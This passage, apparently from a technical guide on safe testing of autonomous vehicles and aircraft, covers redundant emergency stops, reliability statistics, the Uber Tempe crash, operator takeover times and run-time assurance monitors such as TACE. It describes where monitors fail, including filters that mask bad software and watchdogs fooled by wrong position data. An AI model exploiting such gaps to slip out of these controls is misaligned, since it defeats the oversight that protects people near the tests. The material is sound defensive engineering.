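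In earlier tests, a technician had taken these readings from a table outside the aircraft's wingspan. The instrument for that job was away for calibration, so the team chose a handheld meter that worked only close to the weapons. The evening before, the engineer had watched the test director demonstrate the route in a hangar, with no fuel in the aircraft. When the engineer followed the same route the next day, it led straight to a spinning propeller.

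Changing the meter put a person in the danger area, but nobody reassessed the safety review. That review listed three hazards for ground tests but left out the propeller, because the unit did not normally list hazards it considered standard for aircraft. The team also had not briefed the keep-out zones or agreed on a phrase for "shut down the engine". The investigator named incorrect instruction and the engineer's loss of awareness as causes, with poor communication and rushed testing as contributing factors.

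A rule that nobody goes behind the wing until the propeller has stopped would have prevented the team from using the handheld meter. They would have had to wait for the original instrument or find a way to take the readings from a distance. Such a delay is a good sign that the rule is working, even if a team behind schedule may not see it that way.

### Two channels or three?

A team can make a stop more likely to act by adding a second channel, meaning another sensor, circuit and switch that can stop the machine without the first. The stop then fails only if both channels fail. If each fails on one demand in 1,000, the chance of that is one in 1,000,000 (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But either channel can trip falsely, so if each does so in one trial in 1,000, the chance of a false trip rises to about two in 1,000.

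Requiring both channels to agree reverses these figures. With three channels, the team can require any two to agree. The system then goes wrong only if at least two channels do, and three different pairs could fail together. If p is the chance that one channel fails, the chance for the system is:

$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3p^2 = 0.000003$$

| Arrangement | Chance of failing to act | Chance of a false trip |
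|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Two channels, either can stop | 0.000001 | 0.002 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 0.002 | 0.000001 |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |

The best number of channels depends on what a false trip would do. For a slow truck on level ground, a false trip wastes a few minutes, so two channels that can each stop the truck are usually enough. For a drone above a road, a false trip could kill someone, so a third channel may well be worth its weight and cost.

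Amazon's earlier drone, the MK27, used a vote of this kind. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, its software registered a landing only if two of three sensors agreed. The sensors were a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs that the ground pushes in. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that keeping them as a backup might have prevented the December crashes. Amazon called such assumptions irresponsible and said the MK30 was safer than its predecessors and now used several sensor inputs to prevent a bad lidar reading from causing an accident.

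On this fault, the critics have the better argument. Nothing pushes in a prong at 217 feet, so a false lidar reading would have had only one vote out of three. But the MK27 was not necessarily safer overall, because if mud had jammed both its switches, they would have outvoted a working lidar.

### When one fault hits every channel

The mud is an example of a common-cause failure, and the figures in the table assume that there are none. Engineers often allow for them with a beta factor, β, the share of a channel's failures that affect every channel at once. If β is 5 per cent, the chance that a two-out-of-three system fails to act becomes:

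$$P \approx \beta p + 3\left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2 = 0.00005 + 0.0000027 \approx 0.000053$$

This is nearly 18 times the figure in the table, even though only one failure in twenty has a shared cause. Two channels, either of which can stop the machine alone, would do about as well, at 0.000051. The third channel still prevents most false trips, but it no longer makes the stop noticeably more likely to act. Adding identical channels cannot bring the figure below 0.00005, so the team would do better to look for what the channels share.

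A shared cause of failure can be obvious when a machine has many copies. In May 2026, almost 90 of about 1,000 drones in a light show fell into Sydney's Darling Harbour. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) notes that the failure was blamed on radio interference. If each drone had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling, about one would have fallen. The two MK30s at Pendleton also shared a design, and having a second drone gave no protection against a fault in their shared software.

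Standard 319 reduces the risk of one cause disabling both channels mainly by separating them. Each channel needs its own battery, cables and connectors. Builders should mount the two sets as far apart as possible, for example on opposite sides of the vehicle, and at different angles where possible, so that one blow or vibration is less likely to damage both. The channels may share passive parts such as an antenna.

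Placing the two receivers apart doesn't help if both contain the same design mistake. A team then needs channels that work in different ways, such as a radio command and a timer that shuts off the fuel. The standard accepts a weaker arrangement for some remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, where one independent termination path can count as redundant if the ordinary control system can also end the flight. This is reasonable for a mature control system, but not for one that is still on trial.

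### How many successful tests are enough?

If a stop works with probability R each time, the chance that it works n times in a row is Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, a team needs a run of successes that a less reliable stop would have had no more than a 1 − C chance of achieving. Solving for n gives:

$$R^n = 1 - C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

For a reliability of 99.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence:

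$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(0.999)} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

The team therefore needs 2,995 tests without a failure. The number rises about tenfold with each extra nine:

| Reliability to show at 95 per cent confidence | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed to show 99.9 per cent reliability to about 4,740. A crew that has carried out 20 practice stops without a failure can claim only 86 per cent reliability.

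A workshop could operate a truck's stop relay once a minute and complete 2,995 tests in about 50 hours. The result would apply to that relay under those bench conditions, and would be weaker evidence about another relay on a cold, shaking truck. As with failure-free flight hours, repetition is even less informative for software. An explosive charge can't be tested repeatedly because firing destroys it.

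### What standard 319 accepts instead

The Range Commanders Council asks for this level of reliability, 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence, in any flight termination system that a range requires. American rules for civil rocket launches in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) used the same figure and required an analysis to support it. Sweden's Esrange Space Center follows the Council's standard 319 with minor changes, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

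However, 319 requires a predicted reliability, so the builder doesn't have to carry out 2,995 terminations. It treats the requirement as met if the builder follows its design rules, tests the components thoroughly and checks the whole system before flight. The 0.999 figure is therefore closer to a design target than to a measurement, and a review board shouldn't read it as an observed success rate. This limitation is probably unavoidable because the equipment destroys itself when it works.

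The design rules cover faults that would take thousands of tests to find. No single failure may prevent the system from acting, or trigger it in a way that creates an unacceptable safety risk. Analysts look for such failures on paper. For example, an engineer with a wiring diagram can work out in an afternoon what would happen if a connector pin bent and touched the one next to it, a fault that a test team might never encounter by chance.

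Engineers then test the components. In qualification tests, they subject sample parts to harsher heat, cold, vibration and shock than they expect in flight, to show that the design has a margin. In acceptance tests, they check the parts that will fly for manufacturing defects. If a flight is rougher than predicted, the builder has to requalify the parts at the higher level.

When every part of a stop must work, each part has to be more reliable than the stop as a whole. Four parts with a reliability of 0.999 each give an overall reliability of 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. To reach 0.999 overall, each part needs about 0.99975. This is one reason 319 tells designers to keep the number of parts to an absolute minimum.

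### Checks before each trial

A part that passed every test in the factory may break in a lorry on the way to the range. If hidden faults appear at a constant rate λ and the team checks the stop every T hours, a fault that appears between checks lasts for half the interval on average. The chance that the stop is broken at any given moment is then roughly:

$$P \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If a stop develops a hidden fault once every 10,000 hours on average and is checked every 200 hours, it is out of action about 1 per cent of the time. Checking it every two hours cuts that to 0.01 per cent. A cheap stop that the crew tests before every run may therefore be more dependable than an expensive one that nobody has tested since it left the factory.

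The check has to cover everything between the button and the brake, because a green light on the receiver doesn't show that the relay behind it will open. For a ground vehicle, the crew can drive it slowly, press the button and measure how far it travels before it stops. For an aircraft with an explosive charge, technicians can replace the charge with a simulator that records whether the firing signal arrives. This test can't confirm that the real charge is reconnected correctly afterwards, so a second person should inspect the connection.

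When termination parts are reused on re-entry vehicles, such as boosters that return to land, 319 calls for new tests between flights. The team has to replace any part it can't test, or show that the part can survive the planned number of flights.

None of this would have prevented the Global Hawk crash. The aircraft's receiver worked, so any reliability calculation for the equipment would count the crash as a success. A working group needs to assess the chance of a mistaken command separately, by asking who else can transmit on the command frequency, how far the signal reaches and who has the codes.

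Testing a stop can also be dangerous. Amazon uses software to stop an MK30's motor or disable its main flight computer in flight to check that the drone can cope. This is a good way to find out whether a backup works, but two of Amazon's drones collided during engine-failure tests in September 2024, according to FLYING. A team should therefore analyse the hazards of a stop test as it would for any other trial. Under 319, the range's safety staff control the termination system and operate its consoles, and the team running the trial may not activate it without their approval. Before transmitting a test command, the safety staff also need to know about every aircraft that could receive it, including those over another range.

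## Can a person take over in time?

In many trials, the team expects a person to spot trouble and correct it before any emergency stop has to act. With a manual override, a test driver can steer round an obstacle instead of halting in front of it. Taking over has five steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Understand what the machine is doing.
3. Decide whether to intervene, and how.
4. Act, for example by braking or disconnecting the software.
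5. Wait for the machine to respond.

An alarm speeds up the first step much more than the next two. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separates drivers' immediate reactions to an alarm from their conscious ones. Drivers who were more aware of the situation looked back at the road and pressed the mode switch sooner. But once the analysis accounted for another factor, awareness added little to explaining when they took conscious control. Reaching for the wheel quickly is therefore weak evidence that a driver knows what to do.

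### How long do drivers take?

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves but ask the driver to take over when the car reaches its limits. Takeover time here is the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The mean was 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in earlier research, with individual studies' means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four manufacturers' real cars, the mean was 1.14 seconds.

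A test team shouldn't plan around these averages, because a few people take much longer than the rest. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do averaged 3.52 seconds to take over in heavy traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common model for lopsided data, more than four in ten drivers would be slower than the average and one in twenty would need over 5.7 seconds.

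The danger can also keep growing after the driver has acted. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance on ordinary roads. In 2,031 of these, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of those cases, the time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

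Trained test staff should handle some of this better than ordinary drivers, because they know the software may fail and can keep a foot over the brake. The manufacturers' cases are probably the closest match to these staff. But takeover times are usually measured from an alarm, and the software may not sound one when it has interpreted the road incorrectly. Even with an alarm, trained operators take some time to respond. About 19 minutes before the fatal crash described next, the car warned its trained operator that the software was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later.

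### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving software to the car, a Volvo XC90, and one operator sat in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
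|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman, but as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes its label between "other", vehicle and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer round an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds off braking for a second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
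| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Its software had tracked her for more than five seconds without correctly predicting her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement and treated her as a new object. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

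Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay gave the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just make it less severe. It also limited how quickly braking could build up. I calculate that even if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, this limit would have kept it from slowing by more than about 10 mph, so only the operator could have braked effectively that late.

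The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. Uber later solved both problems and left the Volvo system on while its own software was driving.

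The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the vehicle was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that this failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

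Uber had removed the second person from its test cars about five months earlier, after a new tablet made it easier to record events. This let the company run more cars, but a second person might have seen the woman or told the operator to put the phone down. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

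The company had a rule against using phones, but its occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking it in less than a year. Inattention was a known and fairly common failure. A working group should plan for it as it would for a brake that failed this often.

### Could an attentive operator have stopped?

The car came out of a bend about 74 metres from the point of impact, and from there an attentive driver would normally have been looking towards the woman. The time left in which to start braking is:

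$$t = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

Here D is the distance to the hazard, v is the speed and a is the deceleration. The second term allows for the distance that the car covers while braking. At 20 metres a second, with brakes that slow the car by nine metres a second every second:

$$t = \frac{74}{20} - \frac{20}{2 \times 9} \approx 2.6\ \text{s}$$

The NTSB gives a more cautious 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracts the whole time the car takes to stop. It concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That seems right, though 2.6 seconds is not long. It is more than twice the average for the manufacturers' cars, but slightly below the 2.72-second average in the wider research. If the operator had taken three seconds, the car would still have reached the woman's path at about 27 mph.

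Police later tested the visibility from the same car under the same lighting. An officer at the wheel could see a stand-in for the woman from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The test shows that an operator could have seen her, but it doesn't show how soon one would have noticed her, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be there.

### Rules for test operators since Tempe

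When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it put two people in each car. A camera watched the driver, sounded a chime if they looked away for several seconds and sent a report to their supervisor. The company also limited each person to four hours at the wheel per shift and cut the top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph, an operator 74 metres from a hazard has about six seconds to start braking, which is more than twice as long as in Tempe and probably a bigger gain than any training programme would deliver.

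The law has changed less. At the time of the crash, Arizona did not vet companies that tested with a person aboard, and companies could choose whether to send the federal government a safety self-assessment. The NTSB recommended making these assessments compulsory and asked Arizona to have experts review applications. NHTSA (2020), the federal road safety agency, replied formally in March 2020. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, which helps investigators after a crash but does not help keep operators attentive.

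States set most of the rules about who must sit in the car. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that by 2018 federal transport guidance no longer assumed that a vehicle needs a human driver, while some states still required one during tests. As of 2026, there seems to be no federal standard for how attentive a test operator must be or how a company should check this.

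### Safety pilots in the X-62A

The US Air Force has let machine-learning agents fly a fighter jet close to another aircraft, with people aboard who could take over. The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. Agents from four organisations flew it in December 2022, and DARPA (2023) reported that a safety pilot was aboard to take control if anything went wrong.

The programme made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* adds that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. In mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, the agents started with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones, and only after that flew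 nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet (610 metres) at 1,200 mph.

If 1,200 mph was the two jets' closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart. A safety pilot who began to react only then could hardly have moved the aircraft in time. Safety therefore depended on earlier measures, including the gradual build-up and an automatic system of "safety trips".

This system monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the agent, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The pilot can also disconnect the agent by hand. Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* describes the aircraft's own unmodified safety systems as the last line of defence. The Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that after a disconnection "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because the situation still seems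 to be getting worse. Gray said the team rated all these flights low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

Officials said the pilots did not need the safety switch during the dogfights. FlightGlobal reported the same of a flight on 3 May 2024, when Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat and neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. These reports are encouraging but cover only the dogfights and one later flight. A count of the automatic trips would be more informative, because a trip can rescue the aircraft before the pilot has to act.

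The X-62A also hands over control earlier than Uber's car did. Its trips act as the jet approaches a limit, and they steady the aircraft before handing over. Uber's software sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to do anything useful.

Kendall has argued against relying on people to intervene in combat. Even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, and in Kendall's view a person who tries to step in will lose to a faster machine. The argument is weaker against safety pilots in a trial, where losing a mock dogfight does no harm, but it applies fully to collisions, which can happen before the pilot has time to act.

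Crewed tests have continued. In Sweden, an AI agent made by Helsing flew a Saab Gripen E fighter on three flights in May and June 2025, also with a safety pilot aboard. In tests that ended in April 2026, agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept a piloted T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that a parallel programme that month tested rules to keep an agent within limits set by its users. The Air Force's account does not mention how often safety pilots intervened, the figure another test team would most want to know.

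### Aboard, remote or watching several machines

A pilot on board can feel the aircraft roll, look out of the window and take control without a radio link, but may be killed if the override fails.

Someone on the ground avoids that danger but depends on the data link to the aircraft. Dave Roberts, of the US Naval Air Systems Command, told test pilots that an uncrewed aircraft's data link is a flight-critical system, not just a radio. If the link fails, the person on the ground can no longer override the aircraft, which then follows its lost-link plan.

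Even a working link adds delay. A signal that passes through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes roughly a quarter of a second to get from the aircraft to the operator. The operator's command takes as long to go back, so the link adds about half a second, not counting video processing. A direct radio link over a few kilometres adds almost nothing by comparison, although the video equipment may still be slow.

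The wait can be much longer when one person watches several machines. Roberts mentioned tests that might launch 20 aircraft. If an operator checks each one for two seconds in turn, a fault that appears just after a check can go unseen for 38 seconds. Alarms help with the faults that engineers expected. A single command that pauses every aircraft saves the operator from searching for the faulty one, but each aircraft needs its own place to hold so that they don't all fly to the same spot.

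### Mode confusion and over-trust

Mode confusion happens when someone is wrong about who or what is in control. The driver may believe the software is still steering after it has disengaged, or try to correct a machine that is not responding to their input. In Uber's car, any braking, steering or acceleration by the operator disengaged the software. Two icons then appeared on the tablet for ten seconds, and an operator watching the road could easily miss them.

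The person and the system can also be in control at the same time. Wang and Zhou found that drivers started braking or steering before the assistance switched off in 65.6 per cent of takeovers that involved either action. Some systems share control on purpose. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes X-62A flights in September 2024 in which software gradually mixed the pilot's commands with those of a safe manoeuvre as the jet neared a limit. This feels smoother than a sudden disconnection and leaves the pilot with some authority, but the pilot may find it harder to judge how much. In a test of unproven software, an abrupt handover with a distinctive sound has the advantage of being unmistakable.

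Over-trust, or automation complacency, increases as a machine becomes more reliable. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the software driving. Telling an operator to pay attention is a weak safeguard after so many uneventful trips.

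Short shifts, a second person and a camera that detects when the operator looks away are better. On a closed course, a team can also insert harmless faults without warning. This keeps operators alert and measures how long they take to respond when they aren't expecting trouble.

### Calls to halt a test

Sometimes the person who sees the danger isn't the one at the controls. In US Air Force flying, anyone taking part can call "knock it off" over the radio, and everyone stops manoeuvring and acknowledges the call. "Terminate" ends a particular engagement but not necessarily the whole exercise. The caller doesn't have to prove that the danger is real, because a junior engineer might then hesitate to interrupt a senior pilot.

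In the hypothetical formation flight studied by Hobbs and colleagues, the human pilots of both aircraft take control and end the test if conditions differ from those the team planned for. The neural network flying the wingman doesn't respond to radio calls, so after a call to end the test it keeps flying the aircraft until the safety pilot disconnects it. A team should therefore rehearse the disconnection along with the call, and agree where each aircraft goes next.

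Everyone also has to know which words to use. The ground team in the fatal MQ-9A propeller accident had no agreed phrase for shutting down the engine. Even with a good phrase, the call takes four seconds if the observer needs one second to notice and one to speak, and the pilot needs two to respond. That is fast enough for an aircraft drifting towards a boundary, but two jets 1.1 seconds apart need a faster safeguard.

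### When an override counts as a safeguard

A working group can compare the seconds available with the seconds needed. The braking formula gives the time available in a car. For an aircraft that has to turn away from a line, the equivalent is:

$$t = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{g \tan\phi}$$

Here D is the distance to the line, φ is the bank angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The second term allows for the room the turn takes up. For a drone flying at 50 metres a second and banking at 45 degrees, it comes to 5.1 seconds. In the parachute example, where the warning line is 500 metres before the stop line, the operator therefore has only 4.9 of the ten seconds to react.

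The time needed to take over is the total time for the five steps, plus any radio delay. In the table, the remote pilot needs 6.2 seconds, which is the slow driver's 5.7 seconds plus half a second for a satellite link. A team should replace the driver's figure with measurements of its own staff.

| Situation | Seconds available | Seconds needed | Does the override count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, operator watching the road after the bend | 2.6 | 1.1 to 3 | Only if the operator is quick |
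| Tempe, after the software recognised the emergency | 0.1 | 1.1 to 3 | No |
| Remote pilot, warning line 500 m before the stop line | 4.9 | 6.2 | No |
| Remote pilot, warning line 700 m before the stop line | 8.9 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Same 700 m line, one operator checking 20 drones in turn | 8.9 | Up to 44 | No |

A takeover request must leave some spare time, and Liang and colleagues recommend adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. They also warn against making the total too long, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. People may also dismiss a warning line's alarms as false if it sounds one on every normal circuit.

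Even with enough time on paper, an operator can take over only if they are watching, have a clear sign of when to act, and have controls that work even if the software under test does not respond to them. The team must check during the trial that the operator is watching, not just require it in a rule. The team can list an override that meets these conditions as a control in the hazard analysis, with a failure rate based on unannounced practice runs.

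If a person can't take over in the time available, the team can slow the machine down or move the warning line further from the danger. If it can do neither, it should still keep a person at the controls, who may catch something nobody predicted. But the team should calculate the risk as if that person won't intervene, and the trial needs a safeguard that reacts faster than people can.

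## Can an automatic monitor keep a trial inside its limits?

Two jets a second apart need a safeguard that reacts faster than a pilot. The usual one is run-time assurance, which has four parts. The software on trial is the untrusted controller, and it proposes each command. A simpler, trusted controller can do something predictable instead, such as braking or circling. A monitor compares the machine's state with its limits many times a second, and a switch passes on commands from one of the two controllers.

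This arrangement lets engineers concentrate on the parts they can check. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes typical control networks as having two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units each. At the top of that range, the links between the hidden layers alone have about 1.3 million adjustable values. By comparison, a rule that turns an aircraft round 300 metres from a line might fit on one page of code, which an engineer can read in full.

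The trusted controller doesn't have to do the machine's job well. Some backup controllers can finish a mission with simpler software, but a trial rarely needs that, because abandoning a run usually wastes only time.

### When should the monitor step in?

An explicit monitor checks the machine's present state against a formula, such as "height above 100 metres". An implicit monitor predicts where the machine will go and checks that it can still reach safety. Aircraft often need an implicit monitor, because an aircraft still inside its boundary may already be too close to the edge to turn in time.

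A drone flying at 50 metres a second might need about 255 metres to turn parallel to a line. If the monitor checks once a second, the drone covers 50 metres between checks. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the drone could fly on for another second and still turn in time. If not, it starts the turn immediately, so it takes over between 255 and 305 metres from the line. With ten checks a second, it takes over between 255 and 260 metres from the line, which leaves the tested software more room to fly. The test range would still add a setback distance for wind, position errors and slow responses.

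### Replacing a command or altering it

A switching monitor transfers control of the machine to the backup, while a filtering monitor changes the untrusted command only as much as safety requires. For example, if the software commands seven metres a second where the safe limit is five, the filter reduces the command to five. It leaves a command of three unchanged.

Hobbs and colleagues note in their spacecraft framework that filters can enforce several limits together, whereas switching designs generally handle one or a few and may intervene earlier than necessary. A filter also makes better use of scarce test time because it lets a run continue after the machine nears a limit. But it can hide bad software, since a vehicle that finishes its course within its limits may look competent even if the filter corrected it 400 times. The team should therefore log every correction and decide beforehand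 how many count as a failed run.

The choice also depends on which part of the control system the monitor can reach. In a typical aircraft, one program plans the route, another turns it into headings and speeds, and a third moves the control surfaces. A monitor that can only send waypoints, meaning places to fly to, can't directly limit speed or a motor's torque. If different companies built the programs, the test team may have no access to the lower-level ones.

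### A speed limit that falls near a wall

Many filters use a control barrier condition. In words, the safety margin may shrink no faster than in proportion to how much of it is left. In symbols, with h as the margin and k as a constant:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h$$

Suppose a vehicle at position x is approaching a wall at 100 metres. The margin is 100 − x, and it shrinks at the vehicle's speed, v, so the condition becomes:

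$$v \le k(100 - x)$$

With k = 0.5 per second, the vehicle may travel at up to 5 metres a second at x = 90 but only 1 metre a second at x = 98. In theory it keeps slowing and never reaches the wall. A larger k allows a faster approach and later, harder braking.

To alter the software's command as little as possible, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_{u}\,(u - u_{\text{req}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h$$

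Here u_req is the command the software requested and u is the one the filter passes on. With a single wall, the filter passes on the lower of the requested speed and the limit. An aircraft may have limits on position, height, bank angle and separation at once, and the filter then looks for the command nearest to the requested one that satisfies them all. Sometimes no such command exists, for example when there is a wall ahead and another vehicle is closing in from behind, so a filter needs a backup too.

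The condition also assumes that the vehicle can slow down as quickly as the formula requires. The table below shows whether this holds for brakes that slow the vehicle by four metres per second every second, again with k = 0.5.

| Position | Distance to the wall | Speed the condition allows | Highest speed from which the brakes can stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 50 m | 25 m/s | 20 m/s |
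| 68 m | 32 m | 16 m/s | 16 m/s |
| 84 m | 16 m | 8 m/s | 11.3 m/s |
| 90 m | 10 m | 5 m/s | 8.9 m/s |
| 98 m | 2 m | 1 m/s | 4 m/s |

At x = 50, the formula would allow a speed at which the vehicle hits the wall at 15 metres a second even under full braking. Following the limit exactly requires a deceleration of k times v, so these brakes can follow it only at 8 metres a second or less. The team could make 8 metres a second the top speed. It could also lower k to 0.2, which would allow 20 metres a second at 100 metres from the wall but only 2 metres a second at 10 metres.

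The filter depends just as much on accurate, up-to-date position readings. If the position sensor reads two metres short, the filter still allows 1 metre a second when the vehicle is already touching the wall. At 8 metres a second, a reading that is half a second old adds another four metres of error. To cover both errors, the team could set the wall's position in the filter to 94 metres. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its barrier has to be based on turning distance.

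### TACE: a watchdog over the autopilot

TACE, the Johns Hopkins system that turned a drone round at Edwards, is an early switching monitor built for test ranges. In *Testing Without Being a Tester*, Barton (2025) interviewed Bill D'Amico, one of the three people who proposed it. D'Amico recalled that people who watched demonstrations of small autonomous drones asked how anyone could know the drones would really work. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center paid for TACE's five-year development.

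*Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes the first version, in which a watchdog on board the aircraft takes over the autopilot when the aircraft breaks one of the range's rules. The test manager chooses those rules and the response to each before takeoff, and the test director or range safety officer can add a forbidden area during the flight.

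The watchdog acts only after the aircraft breaks a rule, so the limits it enforces must be well inside the real boundary. While the aircraft circles at its safe point, the test director can decide whether to repeat the run, change it or move on to another. TACE also requires a separate control link through which someone on the ground can fly the aircraft directly.

Messages between the drone and the ground wait in three queues, with safety messages first, sensor and flight data second and the radio's own status reports last. An emergency stop command therefore waits for at most one other message. The watchdog can work without the radio link, and losing the link is one of the faults TACE handles. But the positions of other aircraft come from the ground station, so a drone without a link would presumably lose track of those aircraft.

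The other half of TACE is a simulated world. A program on the ground creates imaginary aircraft and vehicles that search, chase and avoid each other. A second program, on the drone, imitates its sensors, so the tested software reacts to the imaginary aircraft and vehicles as if they were real. Testers can put an imaginary aircraft in the drone's path without risking a collision between the two. But the drone physically swerves and may head towards a real aircraft or the edge of the range, so the watchdog is especially useful in these tests.

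### What the TACE flights found

The first flights took place at the US Army's Aberdeen test center in Maryland. Testers wrote scenarios that would lead the software to break a rule, then checked whether the watchdog corrected it. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes the work that followed at two other bases.

| Trial | Equipment | What testers examined |
|---|---|---|
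| Aberdeen, phase 1 | Small Unicorn drone, with a radio-controlled rotorcraft and a ground vehicle as other players | Forbidden areas, separation, bank angle and takeover from the ground |
| Aberdeen, phase 2 | The same drone, with a fixed-wing drone in place of the rotorcraft | Three-dimensional no-fly zones and teamwork with simulated aircraft |
| Patuxent River | Ground-based version that advised the operator | Staying inside a corridor between two areas of restricted airspace |
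| Edwards | Hand-launched Lynx drones | Ten scenarios covering separation, lost links, bank angle and boundaries |

In one Edwards scenario, two Lynx drones searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. One found it and sent the position to the other, which flew over to help and came too close. The watchdogs made both drones abandon the search and sent them to circle in different places. The drones had broken the separation rule by cooperating as programmed, without any malfunction, so a test of either drone alone could not have revealed the problem.

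Edwards also gave the watchdog its own processor, a small Raspberry Pi computer, so that a crash in the tested software couldn't crash the watchdog too. This precaution is cheap and worthwhile, but it doesn't remove every shared cause of failure, because the watchdog relies on the aircraft's own data. If the aircraft reports the wrong position, the watchdog may let it fly out of the range.

Scheidt and colleagues concluded from the Aberdeen flights that the on-board equipment could prevent actions that testers had defined as unsafe. Lutz and colleagues reported that the Edwards flights brought TACE to technology readiness level 6 out of 9, roughly a prototype that works in realistic conditions. These results show that the idea works on small drones, but they come from TACE's own developers. Neither paper gives the number of false alarms or how far the drones went past a line before turning,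 and a test range would need both figures to set its distances for a larger aircraft.

The early versions of TACE needed a custom connection to each type of aircraft. The developers later made it easier to move between aircraft by rebuilding it to work with UxAS, an Air Force framework in which separate programs exchange standard messages. Barton reports that staff at Edwards went on to use TACE in two Air Force programmes, Skyborg and Autonomy Prime.

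In the interview, D'Amico suggested that tests of AI teams may need several radio networks, one of them reserved for the monitor. The machines' own network should be subject to realistic jamming and dropouts, since those are part of the test, but the safety link should not. A range that puts both on one radio may have to choose between a realistic test and a reliable way to intervene.

### A monitor that ends the flight

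Unlike TACE, which is meant to save the aircraft and the test run, an automatic flight termination system sacrifices both, but it doesn't need a working autopilot. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) reports a test of one such unit, intended for missiles that fly beyond the range's line of sight. The unit flew on a crewed NASA aircraft from Edwards on 13 September 2025.

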